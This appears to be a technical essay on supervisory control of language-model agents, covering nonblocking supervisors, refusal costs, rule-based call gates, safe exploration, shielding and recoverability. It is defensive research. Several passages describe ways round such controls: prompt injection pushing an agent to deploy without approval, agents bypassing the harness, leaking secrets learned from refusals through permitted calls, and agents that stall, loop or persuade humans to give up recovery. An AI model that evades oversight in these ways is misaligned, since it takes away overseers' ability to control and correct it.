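If the outcomes of the checks and the review are uncontrollable too, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists. The algorithm deletes the states with an unused approval, then the states from which an approval may follow, and so on back to the initial state. Only six states remain, and the run is already over in all of them. A safe supervisor could still refuse to start any rollout, but an approved release would then wait forever. If the agent could hand an approved release back to a human and end the run, a nonblocking supervisor would exist again, but it would still never deploy anything.

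The separate *publish* step solves the problem because the supervisor can disable it. A rollout can now finish during a freeze without going live, and the agent can publish it once the freeze ends. The algorithm deletes only two of the 32 states, both forbidden because a release went live during a freeze. The result is the same if the checks and the review are uncontrollable.

The fault was therefore in the release process, and no supervisor could have corrected it. In one of the marked states, the release is live, and the agent cannot undo that. The next section discusses whether being able to finish a run amounts to recoverability.

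### What refusals cost

If an agent tries again after a refusal, each attempt requires another call to the language model. Gu and Zhu show that the least restrictive supervisor can then obstruct an agent far more than a stricter one.

In their example, an agent has to get from a start to a goal, either directly or through a room. In the room, it can take the exit to the goal or try an unsafe action, which the supervisor always refuses. At the start, the agent proposes entering the room with probability *a* and taking the direct route otherwise. In the room, it proposes the unsafe action with probability *b* and the exit otherwise. After a refusal, it chooses again with the same probabilities.

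The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room, because the room itself is safe and has an exit. A stricter supervisor keeps the agent out. The expected numbers of calls are:

- **Maximally permissive:** 1 + a/(1 − b). The first call always succeeds. With probability a, it takes the agent into the room, and getting out takes 1/(1 − b) calls on average.
- **Stricter:** 1/(1 − a), the average number of attempts before the agent proposes the direct route.

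For a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the agent needs 51 calls on average under the maximally permissive supervisor and 2 under the stricter one. As b approaches 1, the first average grows without limit while the second stays at 2. Both supervisors are nonblocking, and the agent reaches the goal with probability one under either. But if the agent may make only ten calls, it fails 46% of the time under the maximally permissive supervisor and 0.1% of the time under the stricter one.

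The stricter supervisor is sometimes worse. For a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the agent nearly always tries to enter the room and nearly always leaves it at once. It then needs 2 calls under the maximally permissive supervisor and 100 under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu give a rule for choosing which extra actions to refuse. It requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action in each state. A program uses this estimate to compute the lowest expected cost of finishing from every state. The supervisor refuses an otherwise permissible action exactly when allowing it and continuing from the next state would cost more than refusing it and continuing from the present one. If the cost is the number of calls, the supervisor refuses any action that leads to a state from which finishing takes more calls than from the present one. In the example with 51 calls, finishing takes 100 calls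 from the room and 2 from the start, so the supervisor keeps the agent out of the room.

Several supervisors may have the same lowest cost, but one of them allows everything the others allow. The rule refuses every action the maximally permissive supervisor refuses, and possibly more, so a wrong estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe. The supervisor also remains nonblocking if the estimate gives nonzero probability to every action the maximally permissive one allows. A wrong estimate can still lead to many more calls. If the designer expects a = 0.5 and b = 0.99 but the true values are 0.99 and 0.01, the rule selects the supervisor that needs 100 calls instead of 2.

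For the release agent, the rule can set the order of the tests and the scan. Suppose the agent has run the tests but not the scan, and asks to deploy with probability h each time. The harness refuses because there is no approval yet, and the agent may keep asking. If h is above 43/60, or about 72%, the supervisor does not allow the tests until the scan is done, so the agent never reaches the state where it makes these requests. With h = 0.98, this reduces the expected number of extra refusals from 24.4 to 1.2. These figures come from the formulas, not from an experiment.

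The cost results assume that the agent's proposals depend only on the current state. A real language model may learn from a refusal, repeat the same call or give up. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, measured the effect of refusals on a small language model acting as an agent. The agent ran 949 times each with no gate, a lenient gate and a strict gate. In both gates, another language model judged every proposed call. The agent succeeded in 25.4% of runs with no gate, 24.3% with the lenient gate, which stopped 12% of calls, and 18.0% with the strict gate, which stopped 78%.

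Ray also proves that records of an agent running without a gate are not enough to predict such effects. Two agents may behave identically until the first refusal, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. A designer estimating the probabilities for Gu and Zhu's rule therefore also needs to observe the agent after refusals.

Explaining refusals may reduce the number of retries. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that proposes how to recover from faults in a process plant. They write that the model finds an acceptable action much faster if it is told which limit its proposal broke and by how much, but they give no figures. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional safety system takes over, so the plant does not depend on the model finding an answer.

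Gu and Zhu's cost model assumes that the harness does not reveal which actions the supervisor allows. If it did, the agent's proposals would depend on the supervisor, and the estimated probabilities would no longer apply. An attacker could also use the information.

### From the net to the running system

A supervisor that is safe in the net might not be safe in reality. Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over to the running system under four assumptions, and give an example of what goes wrong without each:

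1. *The net describes the real system correctly at the start.* Otherwise, it might begin with an approval that no human gave.
2. *The net changes in step with the real system.* Otherwise, the interface might mistake the deletion of a live database for the deletion of a test copy.
3. *Every real situation that the net does not forbid is safe.* Otherwise, the designer might have forgotten to forbid leaking a password.
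4. *Nothing bypasses the harness.* Otherwise, the agent might contact the deployment service directly, or an incident might freeze releases without anyone reporting it to the harness.

The designer can keep the agent from bypassing the harness by isolating it and withholding the passwords for its tools. The harness stops and alerts a human if it receives a report that does not fit the net, but even with isolation it can't react to an event that nobody reports. One remedy is to ask the source of the freezes for the current status before each release. Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error.

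The theorem transfers only safety. Its assumptions are too weak to transfer nonblocking as well, because they require everything that happens in the real system to have a counterpart in the net, but not the reverse. For example, in the version with a separate *publish* step, a completed rollout that meets a freeze can go live only after the freeze ends. The net contains an event that ends the freeze, but the company might never lift it. In that case, all four assumptions can hold and the system stays safe, but the run never finishes.

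The guarantee also covers only which actions occur, in what order and how often, not what they contain. An approved patch may still have a hidden flaw, which the validator, the tests and the reviewer have to catch.

Gu and Zhu tested the harness with a script that usually proposed the correct next step. When injected instructions made the script try to deploy without approval, the harness always refused, and the script still completed every task. The script continued after each refusal, whereas a language model might give up. The test therefore shows what the admission rule does but not how a language model would behave under it.

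The test did not exercise the computed supervisor either. The unapproved deployments failed the third check because the net had no approval token. In this net, the supervisor refuses only one event that the tokens permit, publishing during a freeze, and no freeze occurred in the test.

### Checking calls without computing a supervisor

Rule-based tools have been tested with real language models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family, a rule can make it ask the user first. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a chosen action or have the language model re-examine its plan.

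In tests by Wang and colleagues, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, and all hazardous actions by agents that handle household objects. The checks took milliseconds. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the household tasks, these rules detected 71% of the hazards, and 96% of what they flagged was hazardous.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, check each call against rules about the whole run, such as "no refund before approval". Their tool, ContrAgent, tracks every rule with an automaton and blocks any call that would permanently violate one. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven areas of customer service, on tasks that the company's procedures permitted and tasks that the procedures forbade.

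| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the procedures | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker language model, putting the procedures in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The small loss in completed tasks came entirely from healthcare, where success fell from 90% to 83%. There, the agent could still have finished by trying again after a refusal, but it did not.

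According to Xiao and colleagues, another tool, Agent-C, checks constraints on the order of actions while the language model is generating its output. This requires control over how the model generates text, which ContrAgent does not need.

None of these tools computes which calls could lead to trouble later through events that nobody can prevent. Suppose a tool enforces the rule that no release may go live during a freeze, and the release process has no separate *publish* step. Starting a rollout before any freeze does not break the rule, so the tool allows it. If an incident then triggers a freeze, the release still goes live, because there is no call left for the tool to block. The user would have had to foresee this and write a stricter rule.

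Rules can also conflict, as separate supervisors can. Suppose one rule requires an agent to email the customer immediately after giving a refund, and another requires it to make an entry in the accounts immediately after. ContrAgent tests whether an agent could satisfy all its rules together. These two pass because an agent that never gives a refund satisfies both. But during a run, ContrAgent checks each rule separately. It allows a refund because each rule can still be satisfied on its own, then refuses both the email and the entry. A nonblocking supervisor would have forbidden the refund because the agent can't satisfy both rules after it.

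A gate that only allows or refuses calls cannot enforce some requirements. Ray proves that a gate that must never interfere with an acceptable run cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Once the payment has gone through, the gate can't take it back, and it can't make the agent send the confirmation. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such unfinished duties at the end of a session and records a violation if the agent ignores them.

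In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model proposes new targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before accepting a proposal, a program simulates the next 30 minutes and checks nine safety limits. In 250 test runs, the program intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the column's required operating point lay exactly on a safety limit. The check made the column inoperable at one setting where the language model had been behaving well. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the operating targets, the safety limits and the rule for accepting proposals together.

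## Would a nonblocking supervisor make an AI agent's actions recoverable?

A nonblocking supervisor ensures that an agent can always reach some marked state. It therefore makes the agent's actions recoverable only if nothing has been permanently lost in any of the marked states. In Gu and Zhu's release agent, the marked states are those where the run is over, and in one of them the agent has published a release that it cannot undo. Their supervisor ensures that a run can always finish, but it does not make the agent's actions recoverable.

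### From finishing to recovering

Gu and Zhu also assume that no event leads out of the set of finished states. This suits a run with a definite end, but it rules out marking a state such as "old version still running", because the agent leaves that state when it publishes. The standard algorithm does not need this assumption, so Home could be marked in the database migration even though the team left it and came back.

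The release model has one action that undoes something, *abort*, which discards a rollout caught by a freeze. But the designer may consider an aborted run a poor outcome and assign it a penalty. If that penalty exceeds that of about 6.3 refused calls, the supervisor that penalizes the agent least forbids *abort*. The run can still finish, because the rollout completes, waits for the freeze to end and goes live. A nonblocking supervisor can therefore forbid the only action that undoes anything, as long as another route leads to a marked state.

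For recovery, the designer should mark only states in which everything is intact or still restorable, and should include the restoring actions in the model. Suppose a simpler release process starts in the state Old, where the old version of some software is running:

- From Old, *publish* leads to Both, where the new version is running and the old one is in storage.
- From Both, *roll back* leads to Old, and *delete* leads to New-only.
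- No event leads out of New-only.

If Old is the only marked state and the supervisor can forbid any of the three events, it forbids only *delete*. The agent can publish the new version and leave it running indefinitely, because nonblocking requires only that the agent be able to roll back. If the designer leaves *roll back* out of the model, the supervisor has to forbid *publish* too.

The old version may also become unusable by itself, for instance if customers save data it cannot read. This adds an uncontrollable event from Both to New-only, so the supervisor again has to forbid *publish*.

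Few companies want to keep every old version forever, so the designer can add an event *accept*, by which a human confirms the new version, and mark the state Accepted as well as Old. But if a human can also accept in New-only, that state has a path to a marked state, and the supervisor allows the agent to delete the old version before a human has accepted the new one. Ware and Malik's progressive events solve this problem. If *accept* is not progressive, it does not count as part of a path from New-only to a marked state, so the supervisor forbids *delete* until a human has accepted the release.

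### Ways back in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, have studied the same problem. Their exploration methods usually assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other if it acts suitably. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) objects that most physical systems would break before exploring much. A crashed robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover by itself.

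They consider an agent that explores under one policy, a rule for choosing actions, until someone recalls it at time T. It then switches to a return policy that should bring it back to its home state s₀. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

E[P(reach s₀ from S_T)] ≥ δ.

Here S_T is the agent's state at time T. The average E covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

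The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose one of two corridors leads home and the other ends in a trap, and the agent does not know which is which. A way home exists, but any return policy has only an even chance of finding it. A nonblocking supervisor that has to work for both layouts would also keep the agent away from the corridors, because it would have to close both, leaving no way home.

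Averaging the possible environments into one would hide some dangers. Suppose the door home is equally likely to be permanently unlocked or permanently locked. In the averaged environment, each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home. In reality, it has only a 50% chance of ever getting home.

A δ-safe agent may take small risks. Suppose a helicopter manoeuvre has a 1% chance of ending in a crash. With δ = 0.8, the agent may try it up to 22 times, because 0.99²² is just above 0.8. A nonblocking supervisor has to forbid even the first attempt, however unlikely a crash is. Because the risk depends on the number of attempts, Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for policies rather than for individual states or actions.

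They prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a program can check efficiently. It works with the averaged environment and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that meets the condition.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. An example is a rover on unmapped terrain. The rover measures safety as it goes and assumes that nearby places are similarly safe. It enters a new state only if it can infer that the state is safe and can get back from there, through safe states, to a set S̄ that it already trusts. If S is the set of states it believes safe, the states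 with a return of at most one step are

R(S, S̄) = S̄ ∪ {s ∈ S : some action leads from s into S̄}.

Repeating this step until nothing changes gives all states with a safe way back. This is the supervisor algorithm's backward search for coreachable states, with S̄ as the marked states. The algorithm's other deletion step has no counterpart here, because each of the rover's actions has a single known result and no uncontrollable event can intervene. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck.

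An agent without such a model can estimate from experience which actions are reversible. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), a program learns to put pairs of events from the agent's past in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them. The agent can then reject actions that seem hard to reverse.

Such an estimate reflects what has happened, which may differ from what is possible. If nobody has ever restored a deleted file, deletion looks irreversible even if a backup exists. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method considers only a fixed span of time, so it can miss recoveries that take longer, and that it applies one threshold to all actions. The paper proposes a running estimate over an adjustable number of steps, together with an explicit rollback operation.

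Other work uses reversibility to decide when an agent needs a person. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a learned classifier checks whether the agent is already in a state it cannot leave. Research on reversibility continues with *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must learn without anyone resetting their environment.

### Shields

*Shielding* is the reinforcement learning method closest to supervisory control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield in advance from a safety requirement and a rough finite model of the environment. The shield restricts the agent only where an action could lead to a violation. It has to plan ahead. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge.

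The computation is a game between the system and its environment. The shield keeps the system in states from which the environment cannot force a violation, much as the supervisor algorithm removes states from which uncontrollable events lead to forbidden ones. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, as a maximally permissive supervisor does, or replace an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent chooses it. An ordinary supervisor can only block unsafe actions, not replace them.

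A shield of this kind enforces only safety, so it does not guarantee that any goal stays reachable. In the cat-and-mouse maze, it could let the animals reach a position where every door has to stay shut. To make a shield preserve a way back, a designer would have to add the search for coreachable states and alternate the two deletions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites other extensions of shields, to environments with probabilities, several agents or partial observation.

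### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee relies on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, each of which resembles a part of supervisory control.

| Guaranteed safe AI | Supervisory control |
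|---|---|
| The world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs and includes uncertainty about them. | The plant model lists every event that can occur in each state, without probabilities. |
| The safety specification describes acceptable effects. | The specification and the marked states describe acceptable runs. |
| The verifier checks whether a given system meets the specification. | The algorithm computes a supervisor that meets the specification or shows that none exists. |
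| A backup system takes over if necessary and moves to a safe state. | A path to a marked state stays open, but someone has to follow it. |

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and accurate, so they suggest listing the possible behaviours of each person and checking the specification against all of them. A plant model can treat people similarly by representing their possible actions as uncontrollable events, and the supervisor must meet the specification whichever of those events occur.

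The proposal allows a wider range of specifications, including conditions on the probability of reaching a state. A designer could require a 99% chance of getting home from every point, which the logical model of supervisory control cannot express. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0 to Level 7. Hand-written rules for a few easily formalized properties, such as the rules for the release agent, are at Level 3. A Level 7 specification would cover everything humans might want.

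Dalrymple and colleagues discuss formal verification, program synthesis, automated planning and safety engineering as related fields, but not supervisory control. Gu and Zhu apply supervisory control to language-model agents and cite work on shielding, but not the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues.

### What supervisory control offers

A proof about the closed loop covers every sequence of actions the agent might propose, including those that nobody tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. The proof does not depend on the agent's intentions, so it also holds when hidden instructions have taken control of the language model. The harness does not prevent such a takeover, but it limits what the agent can then do.

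Checking which steps have already occurred also catches mistakes that do not look malicious. Gu and Zhu used a scripted test to compare the harness with a simulated classifier that blocks injected requests. The script sometimes skipped ahead by mistake, so even without an attack, about 15% of runs with the classifier ended in an unapproved deployment, while no run with the harness did.

Supervisory control also gives a single least restrictive supervisor, which may not exist for a requirement on probabilities. Suppose an agent must keep at least an 80% chance of being able to restore a file. Job A or job B arrives with equal probability, and doing either has a 40% chance of destroying the only copy. A supervisor that allows only one of the jobs, whichever one it is, meets the requirement because it loses the file in 20% of cases. Allowing both jobs raises the loss to 40% and violates the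 requirement. The designer therefore has to forbid one job, and the requirement does not determine which.

The algorithm can also detect, before an agent runs, that a process has no acceptable way back. It found the fault in the release process that the separate *publish* step fixed. The order of the deletions helped to locate the fault, because the algorithm first removed the states with a rollout under way, which pointed to the rollout's completion, an event nobody could stop. If customers' data can make an old version unusable, the same kind of analysis shows that the company needs a way to convert the data back.

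### Open-ended actions and a fixed list of events

A designer can keep the list of events short by defining them broadly, even though a language model with access to a command line can do far more than anyone could list. Suppose the agent works in an isolated copy of a computer. One event can stand for running any command inside the copy, another for restoring a saved image of it, and a third for sending anything out. Whatever the agent does inside the copy, someone can restore the image, so the designer has to model only outgoing actions in detail. Gu and Zhu's harness already relies on such isolation.

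This works less well for an agent that mostly acts on the outside world, for example by negotiating with suppliers or posting on social media. Such an agent can combine familiar actions to produce effects that no event in the model represents.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But even if such a system had an accurate model, engineers might be unable to extract it or write it down in a form they could check, so the argument gives little help to someone who has to list an agent's events today.

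### Losses that the model leaves out

A supervisor can protect only what the model includes. Suppose an agent writes an email and the state Draft is the only marked one. *Send* leads from Draft to Sent, and *recall* leads back. The supervisor allows *send* because the agent can always recall the email. But the recipient may read the email first, and recalling it doesn't undo that. If the designer adds the uncontrollable event *read*, which leads from Sent to a state with no exit, the algorithm deletes that state and then Sent, so the supervisor forbids *send*.

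The agent could still send a correction after the recipient has read the email. This is a *compensating action*, which makes up for an effect without removing it, as a refund does for a payment. The designer can add an event, *correct*, that leads from Read to a new state, Corrected. If the designer also marks Corrected, the supervisor will again allow *send*. The algorithm treats restoring and compensating alike, so the designer has to decide which losses a correction can make up for. A correction would probably be enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked medical record.

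A supervisor can allow the correction but cannot make the agent send it. ContrAgent could remind the agent to send it, and an AgentSpec rule could send it directly. The published tests of these tools measured how well they prevented harmful actions, not how well they repaired the effects.

Information leaks are especially hard to cover because no restoring action can reverse them. A permitted call can carry a secret, and Gu and Zhu note that refusals can also reveal information. An attacker can make the agent attempt a protected action, learn something from the refusal, and send what it learned through a later call that the harness allows.

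### A way back that nobody takes

A path to a marked state may be long or expensive. Restoring a database from last night's backup loses a day of orders, but in the model it is a single event like any other. A designer can limit the number of steps, as Zhang and colleagues do, or record the lost orders as a loss in the model. Using Gu and Zhu's costs requires more care, because a supervisor that minimizes them may forbid the action that undoes an earlier one, as with *abort*.

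The agent may also fail to take a recovery path that is available and easy. In Rosenthal's simulations of a distillation column, the language model sometimes abandoned the required purity and settled on other targets. When the gate blocked a proposal, it reinstated the last target it had accepted. At one operating point, this reduced the median accumulated error from 6.4 to about 0.5, compared with about 0.38 for a conventional controller. The column stayed close to its specification but did not return to it, which Rosenthal calls containment without recovery. A one-line change to the prompt worked better, reducing the number of runs in which the model abandoned the specification from six in ten to none.

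A designer cannot rely on a prompt to make a capable agent return if the agent has a reason not to. Such an agent could keep working in a loop that the supervisor allows, or repeat refused proposals until its budget runs out. The designer should therefore have something other than the agent carry out the return. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition separates the policy for exploring from the policy for returning. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup system because switching off the main controller can itself be dangerous, for instance in a moving car.

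The nonblocking property suits this arrangement because a path back exists whenever someone stops the agent. But the path must not depend on the agent's cooperation, which the designer can ensure by making an event progressive only if the harness or a human operator can carry it out alone. An uncontrollable event may still disrupt the return, but it leaves the system in a state that has another path back.

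A capable agent might also persuade people to give up the means of recovery. In the release process with *accept*, the old version is safe only until a human accepts the new one, and the agent may write the report the human relies on. Gu and Zhu exclude human approval of a malicious file from their guarantee.

### A supervisor that permits almost nothing

If an agent must always be able to undo everything, it may be able to do very little. Emails, payments and public posts all have effects that may be irreversible. Even a database migration with a backup is unacceptable if the model allows for a corrupt backup. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it too restrictive in most environments to require certain return, because an unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system. They therefore require return with probability δ instead.

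As described above, if possibility is replaced with probability, finding a suitable policy can be NP-hard, and there may be no least restrictive one. A designer can instead keep the logical model and leave out events that seem too rare to matter, but this also accepts a risk, and doesn't state its size. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

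The designer can often change the process instead. An outbox that holds each email for an hour lets a person cancel it, and a second copy of a backup protects against corruption of the first. Neither change makes the final step reversible. The recipient can still read an email once it leaves the outbox, so if Draft is the only marked state, the supervisor lets the agent put emails in the outbox but never release them. To get any emails sent, the designer has to mark a state in which a human has approved the message and accepted that it cannot be taken back.

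The supervisor would then protect some things strictly and leave others to human judgment. Deciding which things to protect is part of specifying what the agent should do, which has been studied relatively little. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions and requirements for the smallest. They also found that controlled evaluations were common but that there was less evidence from sustained operation.
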